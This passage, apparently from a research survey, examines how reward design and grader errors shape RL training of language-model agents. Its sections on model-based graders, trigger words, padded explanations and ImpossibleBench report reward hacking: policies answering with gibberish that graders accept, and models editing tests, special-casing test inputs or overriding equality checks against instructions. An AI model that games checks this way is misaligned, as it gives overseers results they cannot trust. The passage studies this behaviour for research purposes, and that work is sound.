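Such a rule can teach the wrong thing. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, two are correct but unboxed, one is wrong but boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. If only correctness counts, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73. With the format penalty, the seven unboxed answers score −1 and the boxed wrong answer scores 0. The boxed wrong answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 and the two correct ones get −0.38, so training reinforces the box and discourages the reasoning that led to the right answer.

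This explains Llama's trouble better than Qwen's, because a model that already follows the format should rarely be penalised. Zeng and colleagues argue more generally that rigid format rules restrict exploration. Without the rule, training on about 8,000 problems raised the average score across six benchmarks from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen.

### Penalties with no reward for success

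In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested penalties as the only training signal. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write proofs in Lean, a proof checker that accepts or rejects each step. A rejected step is much like a refused tool call. They compared five reward schemes and trained three times with each.

When the reward contained only a penalty for rejected steps, success fell to almost zero in all three runs. The policy could avoid every error by attempting nothing, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap". A scheme that combined the penalty with credit for good steps collapsed in two runs and reached perfect success in the third. The model kept proving theorems under all three schemes without a penalty, including one that rewarded any accepted step, useful or not.

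The obvious remedy is to reward success as well, but that helps only if some rollouts succeed. Li and Shi write the total reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ scores the steps along the way. Within a group of rollouts, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If every rollout fails, both terms that contain $O$ are zero, and the whole update comes from $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ consists only of penalties, training can reinforce doing nothing. Reducing $\beta$ makes no difference under GRPO's normalization.

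A similar collapse occurred in an airline customer-service test. When trained on general precautions, such as confirming with the customer before making a tool call that changes something, the policy stopped making those calls within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, because a correct change requires the lookup anyway, but they did not help either. Rules about which changes the airline allows raised the average training reward from 0.10 to 0.35, while rewarding only the outcome raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

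Penalties worked better when the penalized action was easy to identify and the agent had something else worth doing. On TerminalBench, where an agent works in a real command line, Li and Shi added a penalty for destructive commands to the reward for solving the task. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode and productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model was clearly not avoiding the command line. But it solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

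The same researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, penalising it for rerunning a failed command or editing without testing, and rewarding it for running tests and making real edits. Repeated errors fell towards zero in both penalised runs, but the model didn't fix any more bugs. In runs rewarded only for success, behaviour hardly changed, because the model almost never fixed a bug and every rollout scored the same.

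Which tokens receive the penalty also seems to matter. Li and Shi apply it to the tokens of the offending action, so it does not lower the probability of everything else in the rollout. On a set of file-handling tasks, adding the same penalties and credits to the rollout's total score instead doubled the number of episodes needed to reach a given level of success. Three general rules for assigning these penalties and credits, based on the type of each tool and the environment's error codes, worked almost as well as hand-written ones.

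Penalties may be much less useful if they sometimes fall on valid actions. In another customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced an exact rule with the model's own judgment of its actions. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were valid. Violations stayed at 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the rule, and the model never solved the task, which Li and Shi attribute to the false flags. Their evidence is thin. Success under the exact rule averaged 0.33 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is consistent with one run that always succeeded and two that always failed.

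Neither penalties nor rewards can teach an action that the agent never tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the tool accepted the call and reported success but wrote nothing, which hid the only evidence that something was wrong. The model never read the access-control file, even when its prompt stated the rule, and every method that relied only on reward stayed at zero. A single demonstration was enough for perfect success on new versions of the task. An error message that named the missing permission might also have worked, but Li and Shi did not try one.

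### Cases where strict format rules helped

Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion about format rules. They trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 4,000 requests, each with a known correct tool call. A response scored zero if its JSON was invalid or if it included any text outside the JSON. Otherwise it could earn 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for choosing the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments. Making more calls than needed reduced the reward for tools and arguments proportionally.

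| Model | Valid JSON before | Valid JSON after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 73% | 100% | 3.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 100% | 6.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.2% | 100% | 0.98% | 22.0% |

The researchers had first tried softer penalties, but the models still introduced correct calls with a sentence of explanation, made up argument values when unsure and added unnecessary calls. Paprunia and colleagues give no numbers for these early trials and compare only the original models with the final ones. Part of the improvement may also be unrelated to strictness about format. The extra calls, for instance, appeared because the earlier reward still gave a little credit for them, and the final reward removed that incentive. Although strict about format, the final reward was fairly lenient about content because it kept partial credit for arguments.

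A strict rule was less risky here than in the mathematics experiments for two reasons. Every request needed a tool call, so the models gained nothing by avoiding calls. They also produced valid JSON at least 73% of the time before training, so most groups probably contained some well-formed calls to reinforce. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B often failed to follow the required answer format, so the penalty applied to many of its correct answers.

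A loose format rule can also do harm. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, giving it one point for a correct answer and another for the right format. When the format rule only required tags around the reasoning, the model learned to append endless garbled text after its answer, and the reward did not improve. A stricter rule also required tags around the answer and a proper stop after the final tag, and answers that didn't stop correctly earned no credit at all. Under this rule, the endless text disappeared.

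The looser rule may not have been the only cause, because the first stage of *Ring-Zero*'s training used a loss that gives long answers more weight and so already encouraged length. But only the stricter rule penalised the extra text. Tang and colleagues used the stricter rule in all later training, including for their trillion-parameter model, although they compared the two rules only on the smaller model.

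These results conflict less than they appear to. Requiring the answer to stop makes the output usable, since a parser searching endless text for an answer can easily pick the wrong part. Requiring a LaTeX box may exclude answers that a slightly more flexible parser could read. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping answers easy to check while allowing flexibility in form, which would permit a stopping rule. But the model's ability also matters, and a weaker model might have failed under *Ring-Zero*'s strict format, as Llama did under the box rule.

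### What published training recipes do

Published recipes for tool-using agents treat malformed calls in very different ways. The strictest give credit only for fully correct outputs. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), an output scores 1 if the reasoning and the call are inside the right tags and the call matches the reference in its tool name and every argument. Anything else scores 0, so a correct call outside the tags scores the same as a call to the wrong tool. The grader parses the call before comparing it, so differences in spacing don't count as errors.

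*ToolRL* (2025) scores format and content separately. A response earns 1 point if all the required markers appear in the right order, plus a score from −3 to 3 for the content of the call. Content can therefore change the total by up to 6 points and format by only 1. A model with mostly correct calls would still have reason to fix its format, but format would not outweigh content.

*Tool-R0* (2026) gives partial credit even for format, so early training depends less on the model producing a perfect call by luck. The model earns 0.3 for the required tag, 0.3 if a relaxed parser can read the contents, and 0.4 if the result contains at least one recognizable tool call. The reward is zero if the model writes a placeholder, such as an ellipsis, instead of the content, because otherwise it could collect the format credit without working out the arguments.

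Another way to help a model through early training is to teach the call format first and the tasks later. In the first stage of *RODS* (2026), each turn gets a code of −3 for broken tags, −2 for a call that does not fit the schema or −1 for a well-formed call that fails when it runs. The reward depends on how many turns fall into each category, so an outage doesn't count the same as a malformed call. Read literally, the published formula gives no reward to a rollout in which every call succeeds, which is probably a notation error. Later stages replace the format reward with one based on the share of turns that the agent resolves.

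Some recipes explicitly discourage agents from avoiding tool calls. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) subtracts 0.1 from any turn with an invalid call, and from the first turn if it contains no call. On the first turn, an attempt that is valid with probability $p$ therefore loses $0.1(1-p)$ on average, while not trying loses 0.1, so even an agent that usually gets its calls wrong does better by trying. Because the penalties apply to single turns, a bad call counts less against the rest of the rollout than it would if the penalty applied to the total score.

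*ToolSciVer* (2026), a recipe for checking scientific claims with visual tools, penalizes malformed calls and tool failures, and adds a further penalty if a rollout contains such an error and never reaches a valid final answer. The further penalty gives the agent a reason to keep going after an error, while the first still gives it a reason to avoid errors.

Other developers stop the rollout at the first malformed call and give it a score of zero. The malformed call then scores the same as any other failure, so the agent has no added reason to do nothing rather than try and fail. It can still learn to avoid the tool on tasks that it can solve without one.

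Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a harsher version. Their system, Agent World Model, gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failure. A format error ends the rollout at once with −1, so a malformed call is as far below an honest failure as a failure is below success. The agent commits a format error if it:

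- leaves out its reasoning or puts it outside the required tags
- calls a tool that does not exist
- sends arguments that are not valid JSON or don't fit the schema
- fails to list the available tools exactly once, before any other call
- continues for several turns without making a successful call to another tool

A server error also ends the rollout, but with a score of 0, which sensibly avoids penalising the agent for an outage it did not cause. However, the agent never continues after either kind of error, so training gives it no practice at correcting a call or retrying one after an outage. The same is true of the version that stops with zero. Stopping early saves computing time, but if recovery matters later, the agent has to learn it somewhere else.

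The last two rules also penalise the agent for not using a tool, even when none of the available tools fits the request. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains a weakness in their results. Training raised their 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, from 53.8 to 65.9, but its score on hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models' scores on those tests barely changed. The training tasks also included no cases where the agent should have refused, which could have caused the same weakness without a format penalty. A rule meant to prevent malformed calls did not make these agents avoid tools, and may have made one of them use tools too readily.

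### Other reasons for tool avoidance and collapse

An agent may stop using a tool because the tool doesn't help it enough. The visual-reasoning model that earned reward only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per sample, whereas Li, Zou and Liu's models, rewarded the same way, doubled their use of code. The tasks may explain the difference, since code is very useful for long calculations, while a model can often answer a question about an image without a further visual operation. Neither experiment isolates the effect of refused calls.

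Unstable training can produce a collapse that looks like the effect of a bad reward. Tang and colleagues generated answers with one program and updated the model with another, and the two programs computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. With the standard method, these differences grew until training collapsed after about 800 steps. Correcting for the mismatch kept training stable without any change to the format rule. Removing the term that keeps the policy close to a reference model also made the reward crash.

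The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns advantages into changes to the model's weights, mattered as much in the proof experiments. When Li and Shi rewarded only success, with no penalty, training of the 30-billion-parameter model broke down in three of five runs with one optimizer and in none of five with a slower one. A collapse in a penalized run is therefore weak evidence against the penalty unless matching runs without it remain stable. The evidence against the pure penalty in these experiments is stronger than most, because training collapsed in all three runs that used it and in none of the runs of the three schemes without penalties.

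Single training curves call for particular caution. In an early trial, Li and Shi found that a reward for progress made learning 2.4 times as fast, but the advantage reversed when they repeated the identical set-up. The same caution applies to the accuracy curves in *TORL* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, especially to small differences such as the lack of improvement from *TORL*'s penalty. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is a larger effect, and the way the format rule scores correct answers plausibly explains it.

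If a penalty causes avoidance rather than a general breakdown, the agent should make fewer valid calls as well as fewer invalid ones, but still be able to write coherent text and solve tasks that don't need the tool. The avoidance should grow with the size of the penalty and weaken when a call becomes more likely to succeed. On the smallest μRTS map, Huang and Ontañón saw the expected loss of reward at the largest penalty and full success at the smallest penalty. A comparable experiment with a language model would need several penalty sizes, repeated runs and separate counts of valid calls, invalid calls and tasks attempted without the tool.

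## Training experiments with graders that misjudge answers

A policy whose tool calls are all valid can still learn the wrong thing if the grader misjudges its answers. A grader that is too strict rejects correct answers (false negatives), and one that is too lenient accepts wrong answers (false positives). Most experiments on these errors use mathematics or short programs, because researchers can check the grader against a more reliable one. Training works surprisingly well despite many grading errors, but it works badly when the policy can learn to exploit them.

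### How a rule-based grader reads an answer

In mathematics, the prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box. A rule-based grader extracts the contents of the box, ignores everything else, tidies up details such as spacing and compares the result with a reference answer. Some graders compare the two as text, while others convert them into mathematical expressions and check whether they are equal.

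In an example from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), the reference is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$ and the model answers $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$, which is equal to it. A grader that compares text gives the answer a score of zero because the strings differ. A grader that can do algebra subtracts one expression from the other, gets $0$ and accepts the answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case where algebra alone doesn't help, in which the reference is "3 hours" and the model answers "180 minutes".

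A grader's settings can change many of its verdicts. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests graders on rewrites that cannot change an answer's meaning, so every rejection is a false negative. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on half of the rewrites.

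### Why recurring errors can teach a rule

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random grading errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error also depends on the question or on something in the response, such as its format, so it recurs whenever that feature does. A policy can therefore learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, but not random ones.

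Suppose the reference answer is "3 hours", and of eight rollouts, two answer "3 hours", two answer "180 minutes", and four are wrong. A grader that compares text rewards only the two that answer "3 hours". GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, including the two correct answers in minutes. If the references are in hours on many tasks, the policy learns to answer in hours. A grader that rejected half of all correct answers at random would, over many groups, penalise both units equally and still favour right answers over wrong ones.

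Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with deliberately faulty graders on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true score. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. In one experiment, the grader rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, a LaTeX marker the models often used. The models dropped the marker and reached a similar accuracy somewhat later.

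In a more extreme experiment, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then got better at arithmetic despite the false negatives. A policy can learn the task this way only if the grader accepts some form of correct answer. If the grader rejects everything in one subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there.

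Systematic false positives reduced accuracy more. When the grader accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write something like a program and then state an arbitrary number.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger $t$:

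$$C(t) = \operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would get from a correct grader. "Certainly" tended to come with ordinary, mostly correct reasoning, so rewarding it did limited harm. Among the triggers with a negative $C(t)$ in a larger set, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while rare ones tended to fade.

A grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. With one grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, accuracy levelled off. A version that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

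### Measured false negatives and their cost

Ordinary graders reject many correct answers even when no one has deliberately introduced errors. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge models' answers, after checking that its judgments closely matched those of people. They tested three rule-based graders on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers these graders accepted were correct, but the graders also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on the difficult Skywork-OR1 dataset. On general science questions, one of them rejected more than half of the correct answers.

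The problem was worse for stronger models, because they solved complex questions whose answers the rules could not match. A grader that works well at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of the roughly 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified. They collected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a common grader, rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 of the answers they accepted found only one mistake. The most common reasons for rejecting correct answers were differences in wording, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

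The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, so it is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%, which is the share of correct answers that the graders rejected. The 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of the roughly one million responses.

Xu and colleagues also measured how these errors affect the training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard questions, with eight rollouts per question, and used language models to recheck the rewards. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong for 50% of questions, but the recheck did so for only 35%. For the remaining 15% of questions, the policy had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it because every rollout scored zero.

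Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks any answer that Prime Verifier rejects. Huang and colleagues used a similar hybrid, pairing a rule-based grader with an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy after training, on a different set of benchmarks for each study.

| Study | Policy | Rules only | Rules plus a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% |
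| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% |

TinyV added 6% to training time and Huang and colleagues' hybrid added 26%. Both produced similar, modest gains, though TinyV's may be larger than usual because Xu and colleagues chose training questions known to produce false negatives. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of TinyV's gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues had built from hard-to-match answers, the kind that the old grader had misjudged. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while changes on the other three ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points.

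### When the policy learns to fool a model

A model-based grader can accept "180 minutes" as equivalent to "3 hours", but it can also accept nonsense. Huang and colleagues found this after fine-tuning the small model in their hybrid grader to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet the best policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

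After about 450 training iterations, the reward from this grader rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The rules in the hybrid did not prevent this, because every answer they rejected went to the model, which could still accept it.

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of graders with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Graders that reason in writing before giving a verdict were usually easier to fool than those that give only a verdict. xVerify-3B, which gives only a verdict, also held up in training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. But the attacks did not reliably predict whether the policy would exploit a grader in training. A lone symbol or similar empty answer fooled the original small model 24% of the time and the fine-tuned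 version 30%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original's flaws, so a stronger policy might exploit it too.

### How much error training tolerates

For random errors, the important quantity is how much more often the grader rewards right answers than wrong ones. If $\rho^-$ is the false-negative rate and $\rho^+$ the false-positive rate, an answer with true score $r^*$ (0 or 1) has an expected reward of

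$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A grader that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.85, which means a right answer earns 0.85 more reward on average than a wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that grading errors mostly slow learning when $J$ is positive, and that more training cannot fix the problem when $J$ is zero or negative. Its experiments also suggest that false positives are often worse than false negatives at the same $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that, with $J$ at 0.3, final scores were 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

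*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a conflicting result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found that random false negatives were the more damaging kind of error in work on school mathematics.

Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on short Python problems, with unit tests as the grader. In their main experiment, they reversed all test results for a whole group of rollouts with probability $p$, which changes the expected advantage from $A$ to $(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$. At 20%, the expected advantage keeps its sign and 60% of its size. Qwen3-8B's score stayed within one point of its score without errors at rates up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. The score fell by about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

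Reversing the grades of individual rollouts appeared more harmful than reversing those of whole groups. At a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors. A likely reason is that an individual reversal can create a training signal in a group whose rollouts should all get the same grade, while reversing the whole group cannot. If all eight rollouts fail and the grader marks one of them right, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

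Tolerance for grading errors also depends on the model and the training method. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with reversed rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although the theory predicted only slower learning. In another experiment, with a fixed amount of training and no limit on the size of each update, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

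These results don't establish a single tolerable error rate. Plesner and colleagues sampled new grading errors each time a question came up, whereas a real parser rejects the same notation every time. Gupta and Joshi conclude that exploitable errors are the most dangerous, and that systematic errors the policy cannot exploit behave much like noise. Their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, and they found no training studies of graders for agent tasks.

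### Strict and lenient graders compared

Arunkumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on a task where they could compute the true score exactly. Their model had to explain why a security gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. The gate checked ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out which features determined each decision. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and no others.

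They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with either the exact grader or one of several degraded graders, and also scored every rollout with the exact grader. They call a grader optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. The model's score started at 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | Average error | True score after training |
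|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | Too lenient | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Counts relevant features but ignores irrelevant ones | Too lenient | 0.69 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too strict | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% at random | Too strict | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% at random | Too strict | 0.64 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the gate's rules | Too strict | 0.88, 0.84 |

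With the lenient graders, the model learned to pad its explanations because these graders did not penalize irrelevant features. In one run, it was citing between eight and nine features on average by the end. The grader that checked only whether the features were enough scored these explanations at about 0.94, while their true score had fallen to 0.67. The outdated rules did no clear harm, because they lowered scores without much changing how the explanations ranked.

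Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the loss in true score compared with exact grading:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ is the share of training steps that provide any signal. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for lenient graders and 0.77 for strict ones, so the same amount of misranking caused 2.3 times as much loss with lenient graders. With $s = 0.2$ and a signal at every step ($u = 1$), the predicted loss is 0.36 for lenient graders and 0.15 for strict ones. The researchers' advice is to "bias pessimistic when forced to choose".

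That advice needs some care because strict graders did less damage than lenient ones only when both misranked answers to the same degree. The strict grader that misread 30% of features did as much damage as the worst lenient one. The comparison also mixes strictness with the type of error, because the harmful strict graders made random errors while the lenient ones had a loophole that worked on every question. A grader that consistently rejected one notation would be a better test of strictness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models, lenient graders again did more damage for the same misranking, but the losses were much smaller. The grader that invited padding caused a loss of 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally.

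A lenient grader did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two groups of small coding models on the same 250 Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a separate, larger set (about three versus 105 tests per task). Everything else was the same. Before training, Zhang registered the analysis plan and the largest difference that would count as negligible, 1.5 points.

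After 400 steps, the policy trained on the extra tests was 0.20 points better on new tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The more lenient original tests had raised the training reward by 8.4 points without a matching change in ability. About 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected.

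The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training. An 800-step follow-up with two other model families also found no growth, though it could easily have missed a small rise in one of them. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the tests failed to correct existing errors and did not teach new ones. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

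The two studies' results are consistent if a lenient grader is most dangerous when one trick works across many tasks. Padding worked on every explanation, but a wrong program that passes one task's three weak tests usually helps only on that task. An agent environment could have either flaw. A grader that accepts any final message containing the word "done" would reward a habit the agent can use everywhere, while a missing check in one task would not.

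### Tests that contradict the instructions

A grader can also be so strict that no honest solution passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, by changing the expected result of one test or adding a test that contradicts an existing one. In one task, the correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell models to follow the written specification, not to change the tests, and to stop and report any contradiction, so a model that passes has broken the instructions.

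GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered result. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, returned different results on repeated calls or made every comparison count as equal. These rates count only successful violations, so a model with a low rate may have followed the instructions or tried to cheat and failed.

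Cheating rates also depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, the option to flag a task for a human and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%. An agent's response to an unfair check therefore depends partly on whether it has an honest alternative, and repeated rejections can make cheating somewhat more common.

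Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, with no reward for passing and no weight updates, so their results don't show the effect of training or where a model's tendency to cheat came from. Training on such tests would probably reinforce cheating. If four of eight rollouts cheat successfully and the other four are honest, the cheating rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the honest ones get −1. $J$ is negative because no correct solution can pass, while some violations do.

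The size and spread of the effect are harder to predict. If the tests are hidden, cheating almost never succeeds, so every attempt in most groups scores zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If contradictory tests are a small part of the training data, rewards from fair tasks might outweigh their effect. A policy might learn to cheat only when tests contradict the instructions, or it might learn to edit any test that fails, which would also earn reward on fair tasks. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different shares of contradictory tests and compare how often they cheat on fair tasks.

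## Experiments that train on one interface and test on another

An agent can earn full reward on its training interface by learning what the tools do, or just by learning to write `click` at certain moments. Only an agent that knows what a tool does should still manage when the tool is renamed, so researchers change the interface after training. They keep the tasks and the tools' effects the same, change the names, the call format or the way tools fail, and measure how much of the score remains.

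A lower score doesn't prove that the agent memorised the old interface. The new name may fit the action less well, as "unseal" does for opening a drawer, and a symbol such as `z7` sends the agent back to the tool's description every time. The renaming code may also have a bug. A useful experiment therefore puts an untrained copy of the same model through the same change. If the trained copy scores $T$ on the old interface and $T'$ on the new one, and the untrained copy scores $U$ and $U'$, then

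$$(T-U)-(T'-U')$$

is the part of the gain from training that depended on the old interface. Any difficulty that costs both copies the same number of points cancels out. The formula can still mislead near zero, since a model that solves 8% of tasks has at most 8 points to lose.

### Renamed actions in sixteen environments

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, ran this kind of test in 16 environments, including a simulated shop, a household, a science laboratory and several databases. Their method, PIPE, puts a wrapper between the agent and the environment. The wrapper replaces the action names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back to the original names, so the environment stays the same.

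One version replaces the action names with synonyms, such as `find` for `search` and `press` for `click`. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms had equivalent meanings. The other version uses symbols such as `z1` and `z2` but keeps the description of what each action does. The wrapper rejects the old names in both versions.

All the trained models had supervised training on a stronger model's recorded attempts, which used the original names. "Untrained" here means only that a model was not trained on those recordings.

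AgentLM-14B, a trained version of Llama 2, scored 61.2 on the WebShop shopping tasks with the original names, but only 4.44 when the names were replaced with synonyms and 3.08 when they were replaced with symbols. GPT-3.5's score on the same tasks rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. On one set of database tasks, AgentLM-14B scored 38.0 with the original names and 38.3 with either replacement, while the larger AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols.

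Gu and colleagues compared the AgentLM models with commercial ones, not with the Llama 2 models they came from, which would have been the best control. The symbol version of WebShop also seems to cause problems unrelated to these recordings, since GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols.

For ten of the environments, the researchers tested the same models before and after training. The table shows how many points training added under the original names and under the new ones, with the results for the new names averaged across the synonym and symbol versions.

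| Environment | Model | Gain with original names | Gain with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | +75.7 | +68.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-4B | +57.4 | +49.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +6.0 |
| TextCraft | Gemma3-4B | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | Qwen3-8B | +26.1 | +10.3 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-4B | +33.9 | +10.3 |
| ALFWorld (household) | Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | −12.5 |
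| ALFWorld | Gemma3-4B | +23.0 | +1.5 |

In WebShop, these models kept most of what they had learned, but in SciWorld they kept between 30% and 40%. After training, Qwen3-8B did worse than the untrained model on household tasks with renamed actions, averaging 37.0 compared with 49.5.

It is unclear why replacing WebShop's action names with synonyms made AgentLM's score collapse but barely affected Qwen3-8B's. The two models had different starting points and were trained on different trajectories. The synonyms also differed, with one benchmark's version of WebShop using `query` and `select` and the other using `find` and `press`.

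Some of the smaller drops mean little. Training cut Qwen3-14B's score on a maze game from 100 to 32 even with the original names, so renaming could lower it by at most another 32 points. That game has only 25 test tasks, and two of the other environments have 20 each, so a single task in those two is worth five points.

### Repeating a name the environment has refused

The refusals in these tests gave the agent useful information. In one WebShop attempt, the agent wrote `click[delft]`, and the wrapper returned a message that `click` was invalid and that the agent should use `press`. The agent then wrote `click[xx-large]`. This is blind retrying, because the agent changed the argument but kept `click`, which had caused the refusal.

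Training caused the models to keep using old action names after the actions were renamed. Before training, Gemma3-4B used an old name at most 0.15 times per SciWorld task. After training, it did so 13.2 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.3 times when they were symbols. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from at most 0.01 to 3.7 with synonyms and 6.7 with symbols. The error messages were the same before and after training, so vague messages can't explain the increase.

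A likelier reason is the training data. A strong model that knows the right names makes few calls that the environment rejects, so its recordings contain few examples of a model reading a rejection and switching names. Gu and colleagues did not vary the number of rejected calls in the recordings, which would have tested this.

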